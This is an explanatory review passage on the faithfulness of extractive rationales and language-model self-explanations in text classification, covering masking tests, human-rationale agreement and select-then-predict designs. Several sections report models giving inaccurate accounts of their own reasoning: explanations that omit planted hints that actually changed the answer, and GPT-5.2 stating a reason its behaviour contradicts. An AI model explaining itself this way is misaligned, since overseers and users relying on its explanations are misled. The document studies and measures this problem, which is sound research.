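In the hospital study, Gemini received a code and had to find the evidence for it. More commonly, a language model assigns the label itself and then quotes the parts of the text that support it. Such a quotation is a self-explanation, which the model generates one token at a time, like the rest of its output. Anyone who can prompt the model can get one, without gradients, attention weights or hundreds of repeated runs.

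But this procedure doesn't ensure that the quoted text affected the decision. An attribution method computes its scores from how the output depends on the text. A model that has answered "negative" and is then asked for evidence rereads the review along with its own answer, and it can look for negative sentences whether or not they affected that answer. If the prompt asks for the quotation first, the quotation can influence the label, because the model also reads what it has already written. The model can still see the whole document when it chooses the label, though, so it isn't a select-then-predict model.

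### Is the quotation in the text?

An extract built from sentence scores always consists of the document's own words. A language model can alter or invent a quotation, so the first step is to search for the quotation in the document. *EviGen* (2026), which studies justifications based on clinical notes, accepts a quotation if its string-matching score is at least 90 out of 100, which allows roughly 5% to 10% of the characters to differ. If the model has replaced words with an ellipsis, each remaining piece has to pass separately. The tolerance is useful for stray punctuation, but a quotation that drops "not" from a 60-character sentence would also pass.

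Models differ a lot in how often they quote word for word. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) had several models pick out parents' concerns from interview transcripts, each with a quotation. DeepSeek-V3.2's quotations were exact in 95.0% of cases and GPT-5.4's in 46.9%, or 59.4% ignoring punctuation. The sample was only ten transcripts, and the prompt called for the parents' own words without requiring exact copying. GPT-5.4's low rate may therefore reflect a loose reading of the instruction more than an inability to quote exactly.

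### Three tasks and four models

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, examined the plausibility and faithfulness of quoted evidence. The current version, from 2026, is titled *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* and covers three tasks instead of two. Four open-weight models labelled the texts and named the words that supported each label. The table shows how well those words agreed with the ones people marked.

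| Task | When the model had to give evidence | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences from film reviews, in English | After a correct answer | Mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Signs of forced labour in long news articles | After a correct answer | 0.12 to 0.48 |
| Claims about climate change, each with five pieces of evidence | Before the label | 0.12 to 0.24 |

Agreement was clearly highest on the short texts. The tasks differ in difficulty as well as length, so the figures can't show how much each contributed. A single sentence about a film has only a few words that anyone would mark. A long article may mention withheld wages in six places, and a person and a model can choose different ones for the same reason.

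Asking for evidence only after a correct answer probably increased agreement on the first two tasks. People had marked evidence for the right label, and a model that chose the wrong label would have looked for evidence for that one instead. The results for film reviews and forced labour therefore don't cover the evidence a model gives for a wrong answer, which is where a user would most need a good explanation.

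### Masking the quoted words

To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked words step by step and measured how much the model's answer changed. They did this with the words the model had quoted, the words people had marked, and the words that attribution methods ranked highest.

A masking test needs an order in which to mask the words, and a quotation doesn't provide one. Brandl and Eberle used a greedy order, at each step masking the word that changes the answer most. This favours the quoted words over words ranked by an attribution method. Suppose a model quotes "warm", "funny" and "superb", and masking each one alone lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30 respectively. The greedy order starts with "superb" and scores 0.30 at the first step. An attribution method that picks the same three words but ranks "funny" first scores only 0.10. After three steps both have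 masked the same words, so their scores are equal.

In the experiments, the quoted words mattered to the answer, affecting it at least as much as human evidence did. They also affected it more than the attribution methods' words at first, but this lead is hard to interpret because that is where the greedy order helps. The comparison with human evidence is more convincing, since a set of marked words has no ranking either. Such tests are harder with language models because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, their answers vary between runs, and removing a comma can be enough to change one.

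The attribution methods did poorly at the start partly because they gave high scores to formatting tokens, such as line breaks and the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. These methods explain why the model produced a particular next word, which depends on the whole prompt, including the parts that signal that an answer is due and what form it should take. A transformer can also gather information from earlier words at such tokens. The scores may therefore reflect the computation fairly well, but they are a poor explanation of why the answer was "positive" and not "negative", because the formatting is the same for both.

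Other studies rank the methods in the opposite order. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) found that evidence obtained by prompting was generally less faithful than evidence from attribution methods, though closer to what people had marked. The paper suggests that poor classification may be part of the reason, since some models gave nearly the same label to every text, and removing the evidence then has little effect to measure. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), which studied the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, also found post-hoc methods considerably more reliable, but slower and more expensive.

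### Causes that explanations leave out

Masking the quoted words can't show whether the model left out something more important. *Faithfulness Serum* (Alon, Zimerman and Wolf, 2026) tested for such omissions in free-text explanations of answers to multiple-choice questions, by planting a cause for the model's answer and checking whether the explanation mentioned it.

1. The model answers a question.
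2. In a new conversation, it gets the same question with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If it switches to the hinted answer, it has to explain its choice.
4. The explanation counts as faithful if it mentions the hint and relies on it. A second language model judges this, and it agreed well with people (kappa 0.84).

The table shows the percentage of explanations that were faithful. The first, third and fourth columns of figures come from a prompt that simply asked for reasons. The second comes from a prompt that explicitly asked about hints from outside the question.

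| Hint | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama, asked about hints | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is C" | 36.1 | 59.4 | 54 | 68 |
| Answer described as obtained without authorisation | 8.6 | 48.3 | 26 | 54 |
| Answer in the markup around the question | 3.0 | 7.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer hidden in a piece of code | 2.8 | 24.5 | 14 | 4 |

The figures for Llama come from 1,000 changed answers per hint, and those for GPT-4o and Gemini from only 50. Few of the changes that followed the professor's hint can be due to chance, because Llama changed its answer on 1,000 of just 1,182 questions. In a separate comparison, Llama acknowledged the hint more often when it came from a Stanford professor (21.2% of cases) than when it came from a taxi driver (2.3%).

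The remedy that gives the paper its title uses an attribution method to improve the written explanation. Layer-wise relevance propagation traces the answer back through the network and gives each token i of the question a relevance Rᵢ between 0 and 1. While the model writes its explanation, the system changes the attention weight Aᵢ on that token, in three of the layers, to

A′ᵢ = Aᵢ + α·Rᵢ

If α is too large, the text becomes repetitive. The largest value that kept it readable raised the share of Llama's explanations that were faithful from 36.1% to 47.7% for the professor's hint and from 3.0% to 10.0% for the markup. The relevance scores must have contained some information about the hints that the model had left out of its explanations. Alon and colleagues used only the scores for tokens in the question, which avoids much of the formatting that interfered with Brandl and Eberle's comparison.

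### Explanations of right and wrong answers

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared explanations of correct labels with explanations of wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 25,000 IMDB reviews with 96.5% accuracy and wrote an explanation for each label. Patil trained a simple word-count classifier on the same task and used its weights to find the five words or word pairs in each review that most supported a label and the five that most contradicted it. Explanations of correct labels mentioned 27.7% of the supporting cues and 13.0% of the contradicting ones. For wrong labels, the figures were 21.2% and 19.8%. The pattern was similar for news topics and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies.

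Patil concludes that explanations of wrong answers tend to highlight misleading cues. That is plausible, but the result depends on which label the cues are compared with. The general definition uses the predicted label, while the more detailed description of the calculation uses the simple classifier's label. Under the second definition, if the simple classifier correctly labels a review negative and DeepSeek-R1 labels it positive because of the word "superb", "superb" counts as a contradicting cue, although it supports DeepSeek-R1's label.

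This alone could produce the figures for film reviews. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 cited the evidence for its own label equally well whether the label was right or wrong, and the simple classifier gave the same label on half of its mistakes. Both figures for wrong labels would then be about 20%, close to the 21.2% and 19.8% that Patil found. A faithful explanation should also mention the words that misled the model. Patil notes that the measure compares explanations with an outside classifier and doesn't test their faithfulness to DeepSeek-R1.

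### How these findings fit together

For example, a model might label a film review positive with a probability of 0.95. The review contains the word "superb" and ends with the rating "9/10". Without "superb" the probability would be 0.80, and without the rating it would be 0.50. If the model quotes only "superb" as its evidence, the quotation would pass a masking test, because the word affected the answer, but fail a test like Alon and colleagues', because it leaves out the rating, which had a larger effect. A word-count classifier would also rely on "superb", and human annotators would probably choose it. *Mind the Gap* reports a similar pattern in models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. The evidence they quoted largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully follow their decision process.

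The samples differ too. Alon and colleagues kept only the cases where a hint had changed the model's first answer, so their low percentages aren't failure rates for ordinary documents. Most film reviews contain nothing that works like a planted hint, but ratings, headlines and the outlet's name can have a similar effect, and a model asked to explain its label may quote the prose instead.

### Predicting what newer models will do

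Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short descriptions, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers in free text. Five other language models then predicted the answer for a similar case that differed in at most two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

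(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% achieves 30% of the possible improvement. The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%, so their explanations contained information about how they decide. However, about 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2's explanation for a choice between two groups of pedestrians was that it had avoided taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes of the groups were swapped.

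Most of the improvement came from information that any capable reader of the case could have supplied, rather than from the model explaining itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's own explanation with one by a different family's model that had given the same answer, the score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 30.2% to 28.0% for Claude 4.5. The remaining advantage of self-explanation was small but appeared in all five families, which suggests that models have some access to their own criteria.

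### From words to whole sentences

Brandl and Eberle's results are about words, and only some of them carry over to sentences. If masking a quoted word changes the model's answer, deleting the whole sentence probably does too, though the rest of the sentence may be responsible for part of the change. Agreement with people could well be higher for sentences, because two readers who mark different words in the same sentence have still chosen the same sentence. However, the best agreement figures come from single-sentence texts, which offer no choice between sentences.

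There is some evidence that sentences help an observer predict a model's answers more than single words or the model's own explanations do. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how three smaller models, having answered one question about a Wikipedia passage, would answer another. Showing it the sentence that an attribution method had ranked highest for the first answer raised exact matches by 10 to 17 percentage points. The highest-ranked word made almost no difference, and an explanation that the smaller model wrote after answering added only 3 to 4 points. Because the attribution method chose the sentences, the experiment doesn't show how well sentences quoted by the models themselves would have done.

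*Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of longer quotations. Models were given a contract and a statement about it, and had to decide whether the contract supported the statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it, and quote the evidence word for word. The evidence columns cover the 1,188 cases for which people had marked supporting or contradicting passages.

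| Model | Correct labels | Match with human evidence (F1) | All quotations exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | 0.493 | 48.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6% | 0.625 | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.1% | 0.594 | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 74.7% | 0.493 | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, trained further on labels | 89.6% | 0.564 | 72.9% |

GPT-5.2 had the most correct labels of the four models without further training, but the fewest exact quotations. A case also fails the last column if the model gives no quotation, for example because it wrongly answers that the contract doesn't mention the matter, so this result doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 invented half of its evidence. The versions of Qwen, at least, each gave only three or four quotations that could not be found anywhere in the contract, so nearly all their inexact quotations were close to the original wording.

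The quotations were also incomplete. People had marked about two passages per case, while Qwen typically quoted one. Before the extra training, 83% of the passages Qwen quoted were ones that people had marked, but it quoted only 35% of the marked passages. A lawyer checking a label would usually see a relevant clause but could easily miss a second one that qualifies it.

The most surprising result is in the last row of the table. Nayakanti and colleagues trained this version of Qwen on labels alone, without quotations, yet its evidence improved. They suggest that the original model could already find evidence and mainly needed to choose the right label, because a model that answers "not mentioned" has nothing to quote. The choice of label thus partly determines what gets quoted, as it also would in a model that looked for evidence only after choosing a label.

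## Why a convincing extract can misdescribe the model's reasoning

An extract can mislead even when it contains the sentence the classifier relied on. The reader has to guess what in that sentence mattered, and will usually guess what would have mattered to a person.

### The right sentence for the wrong reason

Suppose a classifier uses only a rating out of ten to judge a film review that reads, "I saw this on Tuesday. A superb film, 8/10. The cinema was half empty." If a review has no rating, the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.30.

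| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Full review | 0.95 |
| Second sentence only | 0.95 |
| Review without the second sentence | 0.30 |
| Review without "superb" | 0.95 |
| Review without "8/10" | 0.30 |

The second sentence looks like a perfect extract. People would also choose it, because it contains "superb", so the overlap is complete. Its comprehensiveness is 0.65, the highest any deletion can achieve here, and its sufficiency is 0, which means the sentence alone reproduces the score exactly.

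A reader who sees "superb" and "8/10" in the extracted sentence will conclude that the classifier recognised the praise, but it relied on the rating. Deleting the whole sentence doesn't reveal this, because it removes both. Deleting only the digits does reveal it, because the probability falls as far as it does when the whole sentence is deleted. A second classifier that relied on "superb" and ignored ratings could produce the same label, extract and scores. Tests that delete whole sentences from this review therefore can't distinguish the two classifiers, which would behave quite differently on a review with no rating.

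Real classifiers also use ratings, though not exclusively. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) describes a BERT-based classifier trained on 5,000 IMDB reviews and tested on 100 that all mentioned a rating. Removing the rating changed the label in 9% of cases. Replacing each rating r with 10 − r changed it in 34%, and giving every positive review a 1 and every negative review a 10 changed it in 38%. The rest of the review usually supports the same label as the rating, so the deletion test alone would have understated the rating's influence. Integrated gradients put a number among the five highest-scoring words in 78% of the reviews, which shows that word scores can expose a shortcut that an extract of whole sentences hides.

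### What agreement with people can establish

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human evidence to test faithfulness, because it reflects what people think a model should do. Replacing one of the two imaginary classifiers with the other doesn't change how well the extract agrees with people's markings, but it changes the explanation readers take from the extract from false to true. Using more annotators, or annotators who agree more with each other, would not solve this problem.

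*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* makes the weaker, more defensible claim that strong overlap with evidence chosen by people is a good sign that a method has selected something sensible, though the selection may not match the network's reasoning. An accurate classifier must get its information from somewhere, so if a hospital record mentions high blood pressure only once, a classifier that reliably assigns the right code probably used that mention. The inference is much weaker for film reviews, because reviewers repeat their opinions and ratings or names can also reveal the label.

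The evidence people mark may not be a reliable record of what influenced them. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research suggesting that people may lack direct access to the processes behind their own judgements. In some experiments, participants gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the researchers had secretly manipulated.

### What an extract leaves out

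Even when the classifier did rely on the quoted sentences, an extract doesn't show how it combined them. Suppose a negative label comes with the extract "Critics called it a masterpiece. They were wrong." One classifier might add up sentence scores, with +1 for the first sentence and −2 for the second. Another might have learned that the second sentence reverses the first. Both would label the review negative. If "masterpiece" were changed to "disaster", lowering the first sentence's score to −1, the first classifier would still label the review negative (−3), but the second would label it positive.

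An extract can also omit the evidence for the other label. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations*, Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a review of a book holder that calls it nice and sturdy but also too expensive, with clamps that tend to fall off. They imagine a model that labels the review positive and shows only the word "nice". Someone disputing the decision couldn't tell whether the model had weighed the complaints or missed them. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves mathematically that methods which explain the predicted label can make that label look likelier than it is, because they may leave out features that don't support it.

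An extract can only quote what is in the document, so it can't show that the classifier responded to something missing. Imagine a classifier that flags an insurance claim for a stolen car because the claim doesn't mention a police report. The extract might consist of "The car was gone in the morning", and a reader would wonder what was suspicious about that sentence. It would be much better to explain the flag by adding "I reported it to the police" to the claim and showing that the flag disappears.

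Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) search for such changes automatically in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*. They object that highlighted text doesn't show what would have to be different for the model to choose another label. Their method masks the words with the most influence on the classifier, has a language model fill the gaps with text that suits the other label, and looks for a small edit that changes the prediction. It changed the prediction for every review in a sample of 5,000 from IMDB. The edits averaged 17% of the review's length, or about 35 words in a 200-word text, so a reader would still have to work out which changes mattered.

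Agreement scores are most misleading when the classifier is wrong. Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*, note that the word "horror" predicts negative reviews on IMDB because horror films tend to get lower ratings. No expert would cite the word as evidence. Suppose a review reads: "This horror film is set in Norway. The acting is wonderful. The ending drags a little." A classifier labels it negative because of "horror", so the faithful extract is the first sentence. Annotators who know that the review is positive would mark the second sentence, and annotators asked to support the negative label would mark the third. The faithful extract scores zero either way, while a method that shows the third sentence could get a perfect score without revealing that the classifier relied on "horror".

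A developer who chooses explanation methods by their agreement with people would therefore tend to reject the ones that expose mistakes. Several of the studies on film reviews and language models can't detect this problem because they include only correctly classified texts. Jacovi and Goldberg consider the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue because it can turn an innocent mistake into something closer to a lie.

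### Letting the classifier see only the extract

The main reply to these objections is to change the classifier so that it can't use anything outside the extract. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) does this with FRESH, a select-then-predict model built in three steps.

1. They train an ordinary classifier on full documents and score the words by its attention weights or gradients.
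2. They keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous passage, up to a fixed share of each document.
3. They train a second classifier on these extracts alone, and this one produces the label.

The word scores don't have to explain the first classifier faithfully, because the label that needs explaining comes from the second. The table compares macro-F1 scores for the best version of FRESH, a classifier that reads the whole document, and a 2016 model by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola that trains its selector and classifier together.

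| Task (share of text kept) | Full text | FRESH | 2016 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences (20%) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| News topics (20%) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Results of clinical trials (10%) | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Film reviews (30%) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Reading comprehension (20%) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

FRESH's score fell most on the single sentences, which average 17 words, so the second classifier saw only three or four words of each. The loss on film reviews looks negligible, but there the classifier saw 30% of each review, typically more than 200 words, which is far longer than an extract of a few sentences. Jacovi and Goldberg calculate that even a drop from 0.95 to 0.94 means about a fifth more errors.

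Jain and colleagues also asked people to label 100 film reviews from the extracts. The people were right 92% of the time with continuous passages from FRESH and 84% of the time with random passages of the same length. Much of their success therefore came from the amount of text in the extracts.

Leonhardt, Rudra and Anand (2021), in *Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking*, apply the same idea to whole sentences. Their model, Select-and-Rank, orders web pages and other documents by their relevance to a search query. A selector scores each sentence and passes the top 20 to BERT, which rates the document from those sentences alone. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the simpler version scored 0.597 on one collection, compared with 0.581 for a BERT model that read only the beginning of each document. It scored slightly lower than that model on two others (0.411 against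 0.419, and 0.303 against 0.313). The rankings got worse when BERT received only a few sentences.

With this design, the extract can show why a ranking went wrong. For the false claim that a commodore ranks above a rear admiral, the selector missed the only relevant sentence in an article about rear admirals. BERT therefore never received that sentence, and the article came 23rd.

Leonhardt and colleagues also planted the sentence "THIS IS A BUG" in every relevant document and trained a new model on the altered collection. The model learned to rely on that sentence, and the selector ranked it first in nearly every case, so anyone reading the extracts would notice the problem. However, this shortcut was a whole sentence, and a shortcut within a sentence would be harder to notice. If the selector chose "A superb film, 8/10", the classifier would receive the full sentence but could still use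 only the rating. Leonhardt and colleagues concede that their ranker may use only part of what it receives.

### A selector that gives away the answer

In a select-then-predict model, the selector's choice also needs explaining. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH can't show why a particular passage was selected or how the second classifier uses it. The selector has access to the whole document, so it may in effect choose the label itself and pass on a passage that leads the classifier to the same label.

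The selector can pass on meaningless text. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show a positive beer review from which the selector chose only a full stop. The two parts of the model had learned together that a full stop in the extract meant "positive". Liu and colleagues picked this example for its clarity, but the problem is familiar. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) lists several earlier attempts to stop such models from choosing meaningless text, and proposes another.

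The most extreme case involves handwritten digits. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a selector to pass a single pixel of each image to a classifier, which identified the digit correctly 96% of the time. One pixel can't show a digit's shape, but its position can serve as a code, for example with one position for 3 and another for 7. The researchers then tested the same selections on a classifier trained with random sets of pixels, which had no chance to learn the code. Its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

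They also prove that training a selector in this way encourages it to leave out information that only determines which other information to look at. In their medical example, a blood test for troponin indicates whether chest pain is likely to come from the heart. If the value is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to the patient's risk of dying; otherwise, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can read the troponin value and pass on only the relevant scan. The classifier can tell from the type of scan whether the value was abnormal, so the extract omits the test even though it determined which scan was selected. In artificial data with a variable of this kind, three methods that train the selector and classifier together included the variable in only 24% to 62% of cases.

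*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines a selector as leaking the label if knowing that it made the selection changes the probability of the label. For example, almost every beer review contains a full stop, so finding one doesn't help predict whether the review is positive, but knowing that Liu and colleagues' selector chose to show one helps a great deal.

Ordinary-looking extracts can leak the label in the same way. Many negative reviews contain the word "nice". If a selector shows the word only when it has already classified the review as positive, the word becomes almost conclusive evidence for the classifier, though it would be weak evidence to someone who came across it in a review. This kind of leak is more dangerous than the full stop because the extract looks reasonable.

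Jacovi and Goldberg looked for leaks in text classifiers by training a separate network to predict a model's label from the positions of the selected words alone. On IMDB reviews, it was correct 69% of the time for the 2016 model and 54% for FRESH, where chance is 50%. It also did worse on FRESH in three of the other four comparisons. This makes sense because FRESH chooses its extracts before the second classifier exists, so the selector can't learn to send it signals. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, the test shows only that the positions contained information about the label, not that any of the classifiers used it.

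Two methods partly solve this problem. Jethani and colleagues' own method, REAL-X, trains the classifier on random selections so that it can't learn a code. On the digits, REAL-X was 93.8% accurate, compared with 97.8% for a model that saw whole images. The independent classifier was still 86.7% accurate when tested on REAL-X's selections. Liu and colleagues add a third network that looks for fragments that could push the classifier towards the wrong label, and train the classifier to treat those fragments as uninformative.

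The test with an independent classifier can fail too. Hsia and colleagues built ten-word "explanations" of film-review labels from words statistically associated with the predicted label, using the classifier only to get that label. These scored 83.7% accuracy on the test, high enough to pass. The test can detect an extract that is only a full stop or a single pixel, but not one whose words were chosen to fit a label already known.

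Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order, which they call predict-select-verify. The classifier labels the full document, a selector then looks for an extract, and a final check confirms that the classifier gives the same label from the extract alone. This doesn't reduce accuracy, and the selector can't influence the label. But the extract is no longer meant to contain everything the classifier used. It is evidence for a decision already made, and the sentence with "superb" and "8/10" would still qualify as an extract.

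### When evidence is all the reader needs

Many readers don't care how the classifier works and only want to know whether a particular label is right. "A superb film, 8/10" is enough to confirm that a review is positive, whether the classifier used the words or the score. Similarly, a line in a medical record that confirms a diagnosis is useful to a coder checking it, even if the classifier relied on something else.

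Pruthi and colleagues therefore treat finding evidence as a separate task. They define evidence as information that lets a user quickly verify a prediction. Evidence in this sense depends on the document and the label, not on the model, so agreement with human markings is a fair measure of success.

One model classifies the text first and then marks the words that support the label. It learned from 25,000 film reviews with labels and only 1,200 with marked evidence.

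| Method | Accuracy of the label | Match with human evidence (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attention weights, no marked evidence in training | 93.1% | 27.7 |
| Attention trained on marked evidence | 93.2% | 43.1 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' model | 93.2% | 46.3 |

Most of the improvement came from training on passages that people had marked. This is a sensible way to teach a model what people accept as evidence, but it may not make the model's explanations faithful to its reasoning.

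Leonhardt and colleagues had 80 people judge whether documents were relevant to a query, using either the full text or 5, 10 or 15 sentences chosen by the selector. Accuracy was about the same in all four conditions, and people took less time with the extracts. The experiment measures whether the extracts help people do the task, although Leonhardt and colleagues present it as a test of faithfulness.

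A convincing extract can be entirely unrelated to the model's reasoning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights would never show what the model had used.

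Evidence is only useful for checking a label if it can also show that the label is wrong, and a system that searches for support will often find some even for a wrong label. Pruthi and colleagues' model can extract evidence for either label. In one film review it chose "an enjoyable movie and a good time" for "positive" and "this movie is unfunny and dreadfully boring" for "negative". In the second phrase the reviewer is summarizing what newspaper critics thought, and he or she goes on to say that they couldn't be more wrong. Someone who saw only that phrase next to a mistaken "negative" would probably accept the label. Seeing the evidence for both labels would at least make them doubt it, and reading the next sentence of the review would show them that it was wrong.
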